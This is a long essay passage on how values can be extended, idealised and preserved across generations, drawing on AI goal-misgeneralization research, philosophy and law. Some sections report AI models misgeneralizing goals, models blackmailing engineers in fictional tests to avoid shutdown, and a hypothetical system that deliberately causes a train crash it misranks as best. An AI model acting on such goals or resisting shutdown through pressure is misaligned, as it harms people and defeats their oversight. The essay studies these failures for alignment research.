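*ProgressGym* (2024) describes methods that predict people's future preferences from a series of past ones and train a model on the predictions, partly so that the model doesn't hold people to their present values. But the same series can be continued in more than one way. Suppose people rejected an answer in one period and preferred it in the next two, recorded as −1, +1 and +1. A straight line through the last two points predicts +1 for the next period, while the simplest curve through all three predicts −1, a return to the original view.

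### Coins, cheese and trading ships

Machine-learning researchers have built this ambiguity into training to see which extension a system adopts. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts on the left, avoids monsters and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, agents often ran past it to the end of the level.

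More varied training can prevent this. When the researchers placed the coin at random in some training levels, agents made the mistake less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level learned to find them anywhere in it. This training removed the ambiguity by including cases where the two goals required different actions. Designers can do this for a coin only because they already know which goals an agent might confuse.

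In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to do without such cases. Their agent trained with the coin always on the right and then explored 50 new levels without reward. By comparing the old and new images, it produced two candidate goals, which turned out to correspond to going right and getting the coin. One version of the agent pursued the average of the two. For another, a person looked at an image representing each goal and picked the coin.

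The agent guided by a person's choice got the coin in 71.7% of 50,000 test levels, and the averaging agent got it in 65.4%. An ordinary agent got it in 59.1%, barely more than the 55.5% for an agent that just moved right and jumped at random. So the method helped, and averaging worked fairly well because an agent can usually get the coin and still reach the end. Averaging would be much less useful if the goals were directly opposed. The researchers worked with Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, and tested its proprietary algorithm on a single game, so other teams can't easily check the result. Armstrong told AXRP that choosing between candidates is often easier than getting the right one on the list.

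Recent experiments have tried to steer how language models extend their preferences to new cases by first training them on documents that explain those preferences. *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) describes an experiment with two copies of a small Llama model. Researchers trained one copy on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by American values. They then trained both copies on the same cheese preferences, which fit either explanation. Each copy extended the preferences in line with its documents. The first came to prefer cheaper art, transport and clothes.

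*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how firmly the effects of such reading hold. The models had to choose one of five ships for a trading run in an invented world. Some had first read documents about dispatchers who followed a charter of seven rules, and others had read about dispatchers who maximised profit. All of them then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the charter and profit later favoured different ships, a large model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time.

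The researchers then replaced 164 of those examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The same model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, yet in conversation it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. Such a small change could have this effect because those 164 examples were the only ones that distinguished the two motives. As the CoinRun remedy showed, a few informative cases can settle which goal a system learns, and if those cases are mistaken, the system can learn the wrong one.

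Another of their tests more closely resembles the problem of unforeseen cases. The models read about all seven rules but saw examples that required only five. The large model followed the other two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that hadn't read about the charter. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The improvement shrank further when the documents described the two rules without showing anyone following them. Baines and colleagues caution that AI companies may use better methods than theirs.

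Anthropic's researchers have had more encouraging results. In earlier tests with fictional dilemmas, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes efforts to train this behaviour out of Claude, Anthropic's own model. According to Anthropic, training on prompts very similar to the test greatly reduced the blackmail but did not improve Claude's behaviour in a separate assessment. Training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs did help, though these texts looked nothing like the tests. The two sets of results may differ because a language model has already read a great deal about decent behaviour, whereas the shipping charter was new to it. If so, training on such texts may work best in cases that human writing already covers, and success there would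 not show that it can extend a value to something nobody has thought about.

### One wrong state on the railway

How much a mistaken extension matters depends on how hard an agent pursues it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI system that controls two switches at a junction that two trains are approaching. The system agrees with people about three of the four possible outcomes.

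| Outcome | Value to people | Value to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

A system that is good at getting what it values will crash the trains every time, because the one outcome it misjudges is the one it ranks highest. Picking outcomes at random would crash them only a quarter of the time.

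Cross and colleagues prove a general version of this. If people value some states more than others and regard none as perfect, there is always a disastrous set of values that matches theirs in every state except the worst, which it gives the top score. Ten switches would give 1,024 outcomes, so a test that tolerated errors in 0.1% of them could pass such a system.

The result is much less alarming if people consider many states perfect. Suppose they consider 100 out of 1,000 states perfect. For the worst outcome to be inevitable, the system would have to undervalue all 100 and overvalue a bad one, so it would be wrong about at least 101 states. The theorem also shows that disastrous values exist, but not that training is likely to produce them.

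The researchers recommend designs that optimise less hard. A *quantiliser*, for example, chooses at random from the best few options. Suppose each option led to one of the 1,024 outcomes, and the system mistakenly ranked one disastrous outcome in its top tenth. If it chose at random from that tenth, it would reach the disaster about 1% of the time. It would also usually miss the best outcome, but that may be acceptable when nobody knows whether it has extended its values correctly.

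### Do people extend their own values well?

People seem to extend old concepts to new situations without theorems. Parliaments clarify old laws, lexicographers update definitions, and trust law has rules for gifts whose purpose has failed. Armstrong's favourite success is the American declaration that "all men are created equal". Its writers did not mean women to vote, but he sees a fairly straight line from their words to the suffragettes. People also rarely pursue one value and ignore everything else. Few could say how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but most of their answers would leave a world with both people and art.

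Armstrong has doubts about this record too. He suggests that people once valued sex and having children as a bundle. Contraception separated the two, and many people kept the first without the second. Looking back, most of us would say this correctly extended what people had valued all along. But a survey taken before effective contraception would have produced very mixed answers, and some people still disagree strongly. He suspects that people keep some part of an old value and only afterwards call that part the true one.

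If he is right, the record is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people judging it inherited the results. Those who admire the line from the declaration of 1776 to votes for women already believe in votes for women. Someone with different views might draw an equally straight line from the same declaration to a society of independent male landowners. One could ask what the declaration's authors would have concluded after more reflection, but we would need a way to find out.

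Death is a better example for the optimists. Many doctors and patients who grew up with the old definition of death lived to see hearts stopped and restarted, and could judge whether the new definition kept what had mattered to them. That kind of check works when concepts change slowly enough for the same people to know both versions. Armstrong thinks people have some skill at extending values, along with many failings. He hopes to automate the process, but doubts that the purely human method would keep working up to superintelligence.

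## Can reflection tell us what our values would say?

The men who wrote that "all men are created equal" never heard the suffragettes' arguments. If someone could work out what they would have concluded after hearing those arguments and learning more, later generations could try to preserve that conclusion instead of the men's actual opinions. The values a person would hold after learning more and hearing the arguments in this way are her idealised values, and some philosophers think they matter more than the values she holds now.

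### From better information to better values

Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, illustrates the idea's appeal with a thirsty man who stops wanting the liquid in a glass when he learns that it is poison. Like the person who wanted the yellow box, he has only corrected a factual mistake.

But people's values also conflict with one another, and facts alone may not settle the conflict. In a 2021 essay on the limits of idealised values, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes Giovanni, who holds three beliefs that can't consistently be held together: that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy a suit with money that could have saved a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

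In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls described a way to deal with such conflicts. Giovanni should compare his judgements about particular cases with his general principles, and revise whichever he finds less convincing until they fit together. Rawls called this state reflective equilibrium. The method requires Giovanni to give up a judgement or a principle, but it doesn't determine which. He could reach equilibrium by deciding that he must give the money away, that distance matters after all, or even that he may let the child drown.

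In 1979 Richard Brandt judged a desire by whether it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that what is good for a person is what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of that person would want their actual self to want. The two selves may need different things. For example, a fully informed tourist has no use for a map, but she would want her actual self to carry one.

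### Yudkowsky's proposal for everyone at once

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applied this idea to all of humanity and proposed that a very powerful AI system carry it out. He begins with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred box A wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this deeper sense his *volition*.

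The system would start with a detailed model of each living person's mind and with its own knowledge of the world. It would then predict what people would want after four improvements.

| If people... | Yudkowsky's example |
|---|---|
| knew more | Fred asks for box B. |
| thought faster | Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks finds a much simpler way. |
| were more the people they wished they were | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred, he would be horrified by the idea. |
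| had grown up farther together | People develop their views by dealing with one another, and not alone in a padded cell. |

Some of these predictions would be much better than others, so the system would also estimate three quantities. *Spread* is how widely a person's possible future wishes vary. *Muddle* is how far they contradict themselves, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are now.

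The system would act where many people's predicted wishes agreed, giving more weight to strong, clear wishes. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The system would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this might not justify encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but would probably justify stopping them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. Where the predictions diverged, the system would leave people's options open. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to predict, it would shut down safely.

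The system's main task would be to work out what people would want to replace it with, not to produce a permanent list of values. The replacement might be a constitution, a better way of predicting people's wishes, or something that isn't an AI system at all. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Tarleton, 2010) calls this a meta-level approach because the designers build a system to discover what goals people would want instead of choosing a moral theory themselves. Yudkowsky was cautious because he expected that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong.

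He was cautious about the proposal too. Two days after writing the essay, he declared it partly obsolete, because he worried that his rules about agreement would make the first version of the system too hard to replace. The essay doesn't explain how to build the system. It is more useful as an account of what preserving idealised values would involve than as evidence that anyone could do it.

### Two essays in two orders

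Even a perfect prediction of someone's reflection would give a single answer only if her reflection could end in just one way. Suppose a trustee in Marin cares equally about neighbours and strangers. She plans to read one essay about the special duties people owe their neighbours and another about why distance doesn't matter. Let *p* be the share of her concern that goes to strangers, so *p* starts at 0.5. She dismisses an essay if she already leans the other way. Otherwise, the essay on distance moves *p* halfway to 1, and the essay on neighbours moves it halfway to 0.

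| Order of reading | *p* after one essay | *p* after both | *p* after many rereadings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers, then neighbours | 0.75 | 0.75 | Close to 1 |
| Neighbours, then strangers | 0.25 | 0.25 | Close to 0 |

She has read the same essays in both cases and made no factual mistake in either. More reading only increases the difference.

The order of the essays would matter even if she were more open-minded and didn't dismiss the second one. Suppose she always moved halfway towards whatever she had just read. She would end at 0.375 in the first order and 0.625 in the second. If she kept rereading the essays in turn, she would end up alternating between one-third and two-thirds indefinitely.

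The order wouldn't matter if she treated the essays as evidence about a fact and followed the rules of probability. Suppose she starts with even odds that strangers matter as much as neighbours. One essay triples those odds and the other halves them. She ends up with odds of three to two whichever she reads first, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. But this works only if something determines how much weight each essay deserves. Someone who believes in moral facts can say an argument deserves more weight when it's a better indicator of those facts. Someone who doesn't may have to rely on the trustee's own sense of what's persuasive, which could depend on what she read first.

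Carlsmith thinks much of real life is like this. For example, someone meets a woman who loves the Stoics and cryptocurrency, moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. Carlsmith also imagines a novel that regularly turns readers into egoists without containing any falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. His idealised self will have to read the novel unless it may skip some books, in which case someone has to decide which ones. Ammann's test for legitimate change doesn't easily settle this case, because the altruist could put the novel down at any time.

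The best reply is to reflect in many different orders and keep whatever the results have in common. Both versions of the trustee, for example, might object to spending a charity's money on a swimming coach at a members-only pool. Carlsmith accepts that hardly any of his plausible idealised selves would want to devote their resources to eating bricks or torturing cats. He could therefore be badly wrong about his values even without a single idealised self to correct him.

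### Who chooses the improvements?

The result may also depend on how the self is improved. Knowing all the facts seems like a neutral improvement, but it may not help Giovanni decide which of his three beliefs to give up. Rawls's method requires a rule for weighing simple principles against strong intuitions, and people may reasonably prefer different rules.

One could let each person choose her own improvements. But she might be undecided about them, and this approach would give her no way to discover that she had chosen badly. For example, she might choose a method that made her beliefs permanent before she had learned much.

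She could instead let her improved self choose the improvements, but then she needs to know which improved self to ask. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting procedure is the one people would choose by the best voting procedure. The improved self's approval of how it came about isn't enough, since someone brainwashed into loving paperclips might be grateful for the brainwashing.

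Yudkowsky answers that people have to begin somewhere, so programmers should make the first procedure as good as they can and then let it work out a better one. That is sensible engineering, but it doesn't guarantee a unique result. He accepts that different starting procedures might lead to different stable ones, and that the programmers' choices could make a huge difference. He doesn't mind this, as long as humanity ends up in a "Nice Place to Live". But people whose reflections led them to different values might disagree about whether a place was nice.

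### Taking advice from a galaxy

Even if a person's reflection could end in only one way, she might still wonder why she should act on the result. Carlsmith points out that no human brain could hold all the relevant information, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with tiny mirrors and intricate patterns of light. It says that these probably aren't conscious and that it can't explain their appeal to him, but that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. If his idealised self determines what he values, the being may be right, but he can't easily tell it apart from an alien with values of its own.

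David Sobel argued in 1994 that an idealised self would lack some of the limitations that "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" (quoted in Murphy 1999). For example, a woman who has never left her valley may love it partly because she has known nothing else. An idealised self who had also lived as an explorer and a banker could remember the valley but might no longer see it as she does. The idealised self could forget the other lives while living hers, but would need to remember them again to compare them with it.

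In *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) examines the ideal of a "birds-eye" standpoint, from which someone could take in the point of view she would have in each of her possible lives. Rosati doubts that one person could occupy it, because someone's character affects how she sees her life, and nobody can have every possible character at once.

Rosati also doubts that the adviser has any authority over the actual person. According to Norlin's (1995) review, Rosati thinks a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Beaulieu (1997) reports her objection that these theories identify people with their current motives, although people may have ideals that conflict with those motives. Beaulieu replies that people's ideals are among their motives, so an adviser can take those ideals into account. Yudkowsky's third improvement does something similar when it removes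 Fred's hatred.

Carlsmith questions why a person's ideals should override their other desires. He describes Harriet, who wants her co-worker to suffer but wishes she didn't. Both are desires, and it isn't obvious why the second should have more authority just because it is about the first.

One premise of Rosati's case is that something can be good in itself for a person only if that person is capable of caring about it. Sarch (2010) argues that none of her five arguments for this premise succeeds. If Sarch is right, a world of mirrors and light might be good for Carlsmith even if he could never care about it. But this doesn't help much with preserving Carlsmith's values, because something he could never care about isn't one of them.

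A better reply is to give the idealised self less authority. Carlsmith suggests treating possible selves as advisers one can trust to different degrees. He would listen closely to a ghost version of himself that could travel anywhere and see how his actions affected others, but was hardly cleverer than he is. He would trust the ghost less if it altered its own mind and built a civilisation he couldn't understand. He thinks deferring to it then would be more like choosing new values than discovering his own.

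Yudkowsky agrees with part of this. He says his system would have no moral authority and he would have no duty to change his opinions to match it. He also thinks that if Fred has heard an argument and still disagrees, his friends shouldn't override him for his own good. But he would let the system override Fred in some cases, because he thinks it could predict what Fred would regret much better than a friend could.

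### Would everyone's reflection agree?

A system that acted for everyone would also need different people's idealised values to agree. Moral realists, who think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, have a reason to expect agreement, since people who carefully investigate the same facts often reach the same conclusions. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argued that moral debate has already tended to produce agreement. He inferred that rational and fully informed people would probably resolve their remaining disagreements, and that moral facts best explain this convergence.

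Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* (2019) challenges the argument. One problem is that people can come to agree for reasons unrelated to the truth. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, gives the example of the Mormon Church, which once endorsed polygamy. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, the church's president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

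Anti-realists, who don't believe in independent moral facts, need another reason to expect agreement, and they might find one in human psychology. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* points out that an anti-realist follower of Kant could expect all humans to reach the same ideals, while a realist could think that human values are too different to converge even though one set is true. Whether people end up agreeing therefore wouldn't settle whether realism is true.

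Even people who start with the same values may respond differently when they learn where those values came from. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) describes someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that a pill gave him the belief. The belief might still be true, but he no longer has a good reason to hold it. Some philosophers argue that evolution shaped our values in much the same way, favouring those that helped our ancestors reproduce whether or not they were correct. A realist who accepts this may have to give up some of her values. An anti-realist might keep them, since she never thought they matched an independent truth.

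Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people would agree closely enough, whether or not there are moral facts. If there are, the truth may seem so strange that people avoid learning it, or learn it and carry on as before. If there are none, today's agreement may not last, just as two people who leave the same spot can end up much farther apart after each walking a hundred miles than after each walking ten metres.

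People now agree about health and wealth partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. Once people had enough of both, they would have to decide what to use them for. Even two people who wanted as much pleasure as possible might disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of brain could produce them most efficiently. If people could also alter their minds as they reflected, they might end up disagreeing even more.

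These are strong reasons to doubt very exact agreement. But Moorhouse and MacAskill assume the best futures are a narrow target, so a small difference in values can leave each side without most of what it wants. People who would be happy with many different futures would not need to agree nearly as closely.

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) allows anti-realists to replace talk of the "correct" moral view with "the preferences I'd have given some ideal reflective process". Realists and anti-realists can then discuss how to improve the future without first settling whether moral facts exist. But if different processes would give the same person different preferences, the anti-realist still has to say which process she means.

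### Compromise without agreement

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about trade between people whose values still differ. Suppose most people want a better version of ordinary life, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. If the majority got the Milky Way and the minority got every other reachable galaxy, both groups would have nearly everything they wanted.

Sometimes the same resources can even satisfy people with different values. A society whose members were both blissful and wise might satisfy those who value only bliss and those who mainly value wisdom. But similar values don't always make a bargain easier. Two people who think worship is all-important but follow different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

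The freedom to bargain also makes threats possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she could threaten to mistreat many animals unless he gives her what she wants. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that, on many moral views, carrying out even a small number of threats could destroy most of the future's value. Trade also does little to protect values whose supporters have no power, since those supporters have nothing to bargain with.

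Yudkowsky faces a similar problem. He accepts that if 80% of people had selfish predicted wishes, those people might vote to exclude the other 20%. He suggests a possible safeguard, a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and could stop the system but not change what it did. The judge would find it hard to tell a disaster from progress. Yudkowsky notes that even most American abolitionists in 1800 would have found interracial marriage disgusting. A judge from that time might have rejected a future much better than his own time.

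### What a trustee could pass on

If a person's reflection can end in several ways, there is no single set of values she would have reached for others to preserve. But they can preserve her starting point and the procedure she wanted to follow. The Marin trustee could leave her successors a record of her equal concern for neighbours and strangers, both essays, and her rules for weighing them. Two successors could follow these equally faithfully, yet one might spend the money at home and the other abroad because they read the essays in different orders.

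Her instructions would still rule some things out. Neither successor could keep the money for himself, and one who hid an essay from the others would break her rules even if he reached a conclusion she might have reached. People could therefore check whether her successors had followed her procedure, although they couldn't check the successors' conclusions against a single right answer.

Someone would still have to choose which essay to read first. The successors could toss a coin, or try both orders and divide the money between the results. They could also delay irreversible decisions, which is one reason some people propose a long reflection before humanity settles its future. Unless the trustee had said how to choose among these options, her original values wouldn't settle the matter, so her successors would have to rely partly on their own values.

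## Is a vague value easier to keep than a precise one?

The Marin trustee could have left her successors fewer of these decisions by giving them more detailed instructions, such as to spend exactly half the money outside the county. But they would then have had more ways to go wrong, and a good reason to break the rule if an earthquake devastated Marin. Concluding from this that vague values last longer confuses two different questions.

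### Detail and fidelity

How detailed a value is and how faithfully later people keep it are separate questions. Suppose a country's founders want to protect democracy. They could pass on a general aim, roughly that voters can remove their rulers, or a full electoral code that covers who may vote, where district boundaries run and how officials count the ballots. Later generations could be faithful or unfaithful to either.

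| What the founders pass on | High fidelity | Low fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| "Protect democracy" | Citizens vote by methods the founders never imagined, but they can still remove a government they dislike. | Officials still promise to protect democracy, but they now mean the rule of one party that claims to know what the people need. |
| A full electoral code | Officials register voters, draw boundaries and count ballots just as the founders would have done. | The code is as long as ever, but successive governments have rewritten most of it. |

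A country can keep one of these values and lose the other. If the rewriting gave women the vote, the country has departed from the founders' code but may have become more democratic. A country can also follow the code and become less democratic. Suppose the code gives every town one seat, which at first represents voters about equally. Over a century, most people move to a single city, which still has one seat. A small minority of voters now elects nearly the whole parliament, although officials have followed every clause.

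Few codes correctly state what democracy requires in every possible case. If this one had, keeping it would always have kept democracy too, so the vague aim could never have been harder to keep than the code.

### A value that wanders

A simple model shows how much a looser standard might help. In it, a value is a point that starts at 0 on a line and moves one unit left or right at each step, with equal chances. The value survives until it first reaches a distance *r* from the start. The vaguer the value, the larger *r* is.

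If the value is now at *x*, its squared distance from the start will next be (*x* + 1)² or (*x* − 1)². The average of these is *x*² + 1, so the squared distance grows by one per step on average. The value fails when the squared distance reaches *r*², so it lasts *r*² steps on average. The table compares this with the result when steps favour one direction.

| How the value moves | Average steps until it fails, *r* = 10 | Average steps until it fails, *r* = 100 |
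|---|---|---|
| Either way with equal chances | 100 | 10,000 |
| One way 55% of the time | About 76 | About 1,000 |
| Always the same way | 10 | 100 |

When preferences change at random, many of the changes cancel out, and a vague value that tolerates ten times as much drift as a precise one lasts a hundred times longer. Even a slight bias in one direction removes most of that advantage, so vagueness helps much less against steady pressures, such as growing prosperity or rival groups that grow faster.

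Something that draws the value back towards its starting point can help more than a wider tolerance. Suppose each generation rereads a founding text and moves a tenth of the way back to the start before it takes its own step. If *s* is the average squared distance, it settles where

*s* = 0.9² × *s* + 1, so *s* = 1/0.19 ≈ 5.3

The value's typical distance from the start is then about 2.3, however long the process runs. Without the pull, it would be about 100 after 10,000 steps. In this model the value can never reach 10, even if every step goes the same way, because at that distance the pull would cancel a whole step. With a pull of only a hundredth, the typical distance would be about 7 and the limit would be 100. Real changes vary in size, so an unusually large one could still carry a value past the limit. The pull also has to come from something that doesn't change, so it doesn't help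 a generation that compares itself only with its parents.

### The price of a wider tolerance

A vague value lasts longer partly because it accepts more outcomes. If possible outcomes run from −1,000 to 1,000, accepting anything within 10 of the target covers about 1% of them, and accepting anything within 100 covers about 10%. Some of the additional outcomes may be ones the founders hoped to prevent. For example, if every country with elections counts as a democracy, democracy will seem very durable, because the count includes countries where the same person wins every election.

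Widening the tolerance allows much more variation when a value can change in several respects at once. Democracies, for example, differ in who may vote, how free the press is and how independent the courts are. With three such respects, a tolerance ten times wider allows a thousand times as many combinations. If each step still has a length of 1 and a random direction, the expected survival time rises only a hundredfold, as before.

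The model also assumes that the way people state a value has no effect on how it changes. In practice, a general phrase may allow changes that a detailed one would have prevented.

### One more turn of the dial

The philosopher Warren Quinn invented a puzzle that shows how this can happen. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, describe a woman who wears a device that can give her a constant electric shock. She receives $100,000 each time she turns its dial up one setting. She can't feel any difference between adjacent settings, and she can never turn the dial back down. Each turn seems well worth making for the money. But if she accepts every offer, she will end up in unbearable pain and would gladly return all the money to be back where she started.

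A society can lose a vague value in the same way. Suppose a government postpones an election by a day because of a storm, and then another because the roads are still blocked. No single day's delay ends democracy, so each one seems acceptable, but enough of them would leave the government in power for life.

Tenenbaum and Raffman explain the puzzle by comparing it to writing a book. Reading any one newspaper article on a Sunday afternoon won't stop an author from finishing her book, but if she always reads one more, she will never finish. Both women have what Tenenbaum and Raffman call a vague project, which requires enough actions of a certain kind but no particular one of them. They conclude that a pattern of choices can be irrational even when none of the choices is. The woman with the dial must stop somewhere acceptable, but she may stop at a given setting without first finding a sharp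 limit, even though one more turn, taken by itself, would be a good bargain.

Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy think she has overlooked a limit. If she tried each setting many times, she might call one "moderately painful" on 3.7% of occasions and the next on 4%. That would be evidence of a small difference in pain, and at some setting the difference should outweigh the money. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply with the case of a smoker. If every cigarette carries the same small, independent risk of cancer, the thousandth offers the same trade as the first. Under a theory that evaluates each cigarette separately, he should therefore smoke all of them or none, though it seems sensible to smoke a few and stop. Risks to democracy can add up in the same way. If each emergency law had an independent 1% chance of letting a government entrench itself, a hundred of them would together have a 63% chance.

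Their solution relies on the woman seeing the whole series of choices. They contrast her with a man whose amnesia keeps him from remembering earlier turns of the dial, and who never expects any more. He ends up in the same agony, though each of his choices was reasonable given what he knew. Generations are often more like him, since each inherits its starting point and may not know how far earlier generations have already moved. To keep a vague value, successive generations need a record of where the first one began and someone who checks it.

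They could also set a limit in advance. The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks the woman should plan to stop at, say, the twenty-fifth setting and stick to that. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that if she stopped at the twenty-sixth, she would be $100,000 richer and feel no worse, so it's hard to see why that would be irrational. But they accept that she should keep to the plan if she would otherwise continue to the last setting. Founders who expect forgetful successors are in roughly that position, and they may be wise to forbid any delay of more than thirty days, even though nothing special happens on the thirty-first.

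### Caring about something with no sharp edge

Nobody values a thirty-day limit for its own sake. It is less obvious whether anyone can sensibly value democracy for its own sake if it has no sharp boundary. Andrew Bacon argued in 2018 that it is never rational to care intrinsically about a vague matter. Spencer (2022), in *Intrinsically Desiring the Vague*, replies that this is true of some vague matters but not others.

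Suppose you know exactly how much a sensation hurts, and it is a borderline case of pain. Spencer thinks it would be bizarre to keep hoping that it didn't count as pain, because what you cared about was how much it hurt. He says the same about whether a relationship counts as a friendship once you know everything precise about it.

But Spencer thinks moral permission is different. In his example, Darryl looks away from his two-year-old daughter in a park for 31 seconds. One second would have been fine and five minutes would not, so 31 seconds may be a borderline case. Even if Darryl knew every precise fact about what he did, he could still reasonably hope that he hadn't done anything wrong. Spencer says we would worry about a father who didn't care whether he had.

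Democracy seems closer to pain. If we knew exactly who could vote, what newspapers could print and how easily voters could remove the government, it would be odd to keep worrying about whether the country was a democracy. (Whether its citizens ought to obey its laws seems more like Darryl's question.) So people who want to pass on democracy probably want to pass on a collection of more definite things. Successors who kept only the word would have kept nothing of value, though the word is still useful because nobody knows all the definite facts.

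Spencer assumes that matters can be vague in Bacon's sense only to see what would follow. He doesn't claim to have shown that they can, and most philosophers deny it.

### Preferences that fix only a range

If founders write down only the definite things and leave out the vague word, the document may be more definite than their wishes. In *The precision fallacy* (2026), the philosopher Johanna Thoma makes this point about economists who correct people's inconsistent choices by working out what those people would prefer if they were fully rational.

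Thoma's example is a person who wants a tasteful flat. Replacing one ornate golden door handle can't turn a tasteless flat into a tasteful one, so the wish has no sharp boundary. Standard economic theory requires one, but the theory and the wish together need not determine where it goes. Thoma argues that until the person draws the line, there may be no fact about which precise preference is theirs. Anyone else who writes a precise version will add judgments that weren't part of the wish, so a more detailed record of a vague value can be less faithful.

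*Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) makes good use of this vagueness in discussing policies that change the preferences people use to judge them. For example, many residents of Ljubljana objected to a planned ban on cars in the city centre, but most people approved once the ban was in place. Some of them may have learned that their fears were mistaken. Others may have preferred whatever arrangement already existed, in which case the ban was a mistake according to their earlier preferences and an improvement according to their later ones.

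The article proposes that we treat such preferences as marking out a range. Simon has a standing ticket for a football match. He would sell it for €20 when he is thinking about his career and for €30 when he is thinking about the game. He would want €100 if he wrongly believed that it came with a seat. We can ignore the last figure because it rests on a mistake, and say that the ticket is worth between €20 and €30 to him. Getting him one for €10 would be good for him by either standard. At €25, his preferences don't settle whether it would be.

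We can use the same method to judge a policy that changes how people think. Suppose a government might require everyone to buy an efficient appliance that has an even chance of saving the buyer €1,500 or costing her €1,000. She now gives losses twice the weight of gains, but she would weigh them equally once the requirement made the gamble seem normal.

By her present preferences: 0.5 × 1,500 − 0.5 × 2 × 1,000 = −€250

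By her later preferences: 0.5 × 1,500 − 0.5 × 1,000 = +€250

The range includes both a loss and a gain, so it doesn't settle what the government should do. The article would use other evidence to decide, such as a trial of how buyers fare. It treats preferences as evidence of what is good for people, and other evidence can supplement them. But the government's choice would have to stay within the range, because people wouldn't choose a result outside it for themselves in any acceptable circumstances.

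This is a reasonable way to judge a policy without deciding whether the earlier or the later preference is the true one. But it has the same weakness as a wide tolerance. The more a government can change what people want, the wider the range becomes. If a government could make people content under one-party rule, the range would include their contentment, and their preferences would no longer count clearly against one-party rule. Ignoring misinformed preferences won't help if the contented people have their facts right. The range needs a further test of which circumstances count, such as Ammann's test of whether people could have slowed or stopped the change.

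### Rules, standards and failed gifts

Lawyers know this problem as the choice between rules and standards. A rule settles most cases beforehand, as when a law requires trials to begin within 90 days. A standard, such as "within a reasonable time", leaves more for judges to decide when a case arises.

Standards can slip in the same way as the dial. Suppose the first court accepts a delay of 60 days, and each later court accepts 5% more than the one before, an increase that seems too small to dispute. After fifty increases, the accepted delay is 60 × 1.05⁵⁰, or about 690 days. If every court instead compared its case with the first one and allowed at most 25% more, the delay could never exceed 75 days, even though the standard would be just as vague.

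A 90-day rule would also stop the slide, but it might free a dangerous suspect because a flood closed the court on the last day. Legislators can add an exception for "good cause", which prevents that result but brings back some of the vagueness.

Cy-près, which the San Francisco Foundation invoked over Mrs Buck's will, combines the two differently, because a court turns to the donor's general purpose only after her precise instructions have failed. A donor might, for example, have left money for a hospital that treated only smallpox. Now that smallpox is gone, a court could redirect the money to treating other infections if she had also wanted to help the sick more generally. If she had wanted a smallpox hospital or nothing, the gift would fail. Her vague purpose makes the money useful for longer, but trustees can't appeal to it just because her instructions have become inconvenient.

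In the Buck case, the precise part of the will proved harder to evade than the vague part. The Foundation had to ask a court in public for permission to spend money outside Marin, and it lost. But it needed only a generous reading of the will's charitable purposes to pay for a swimming coach at a members-only pool. One case can't show that this is typical, but it does illustrate how precise terms make it easy for other people to see when someone has broken them.

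### Why detailed constitutions last longer

Evidence from constitutions suggests that detail helps them last, which counts against the idea that vagueness generally helps things endure. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton assembled a record of 792 new constitutions since 1789 and estimated that more than half would not last twenty years. Their *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) names three design features that help a constitution survive: flexibility, specificity, and the inclusion of many groups in making it.

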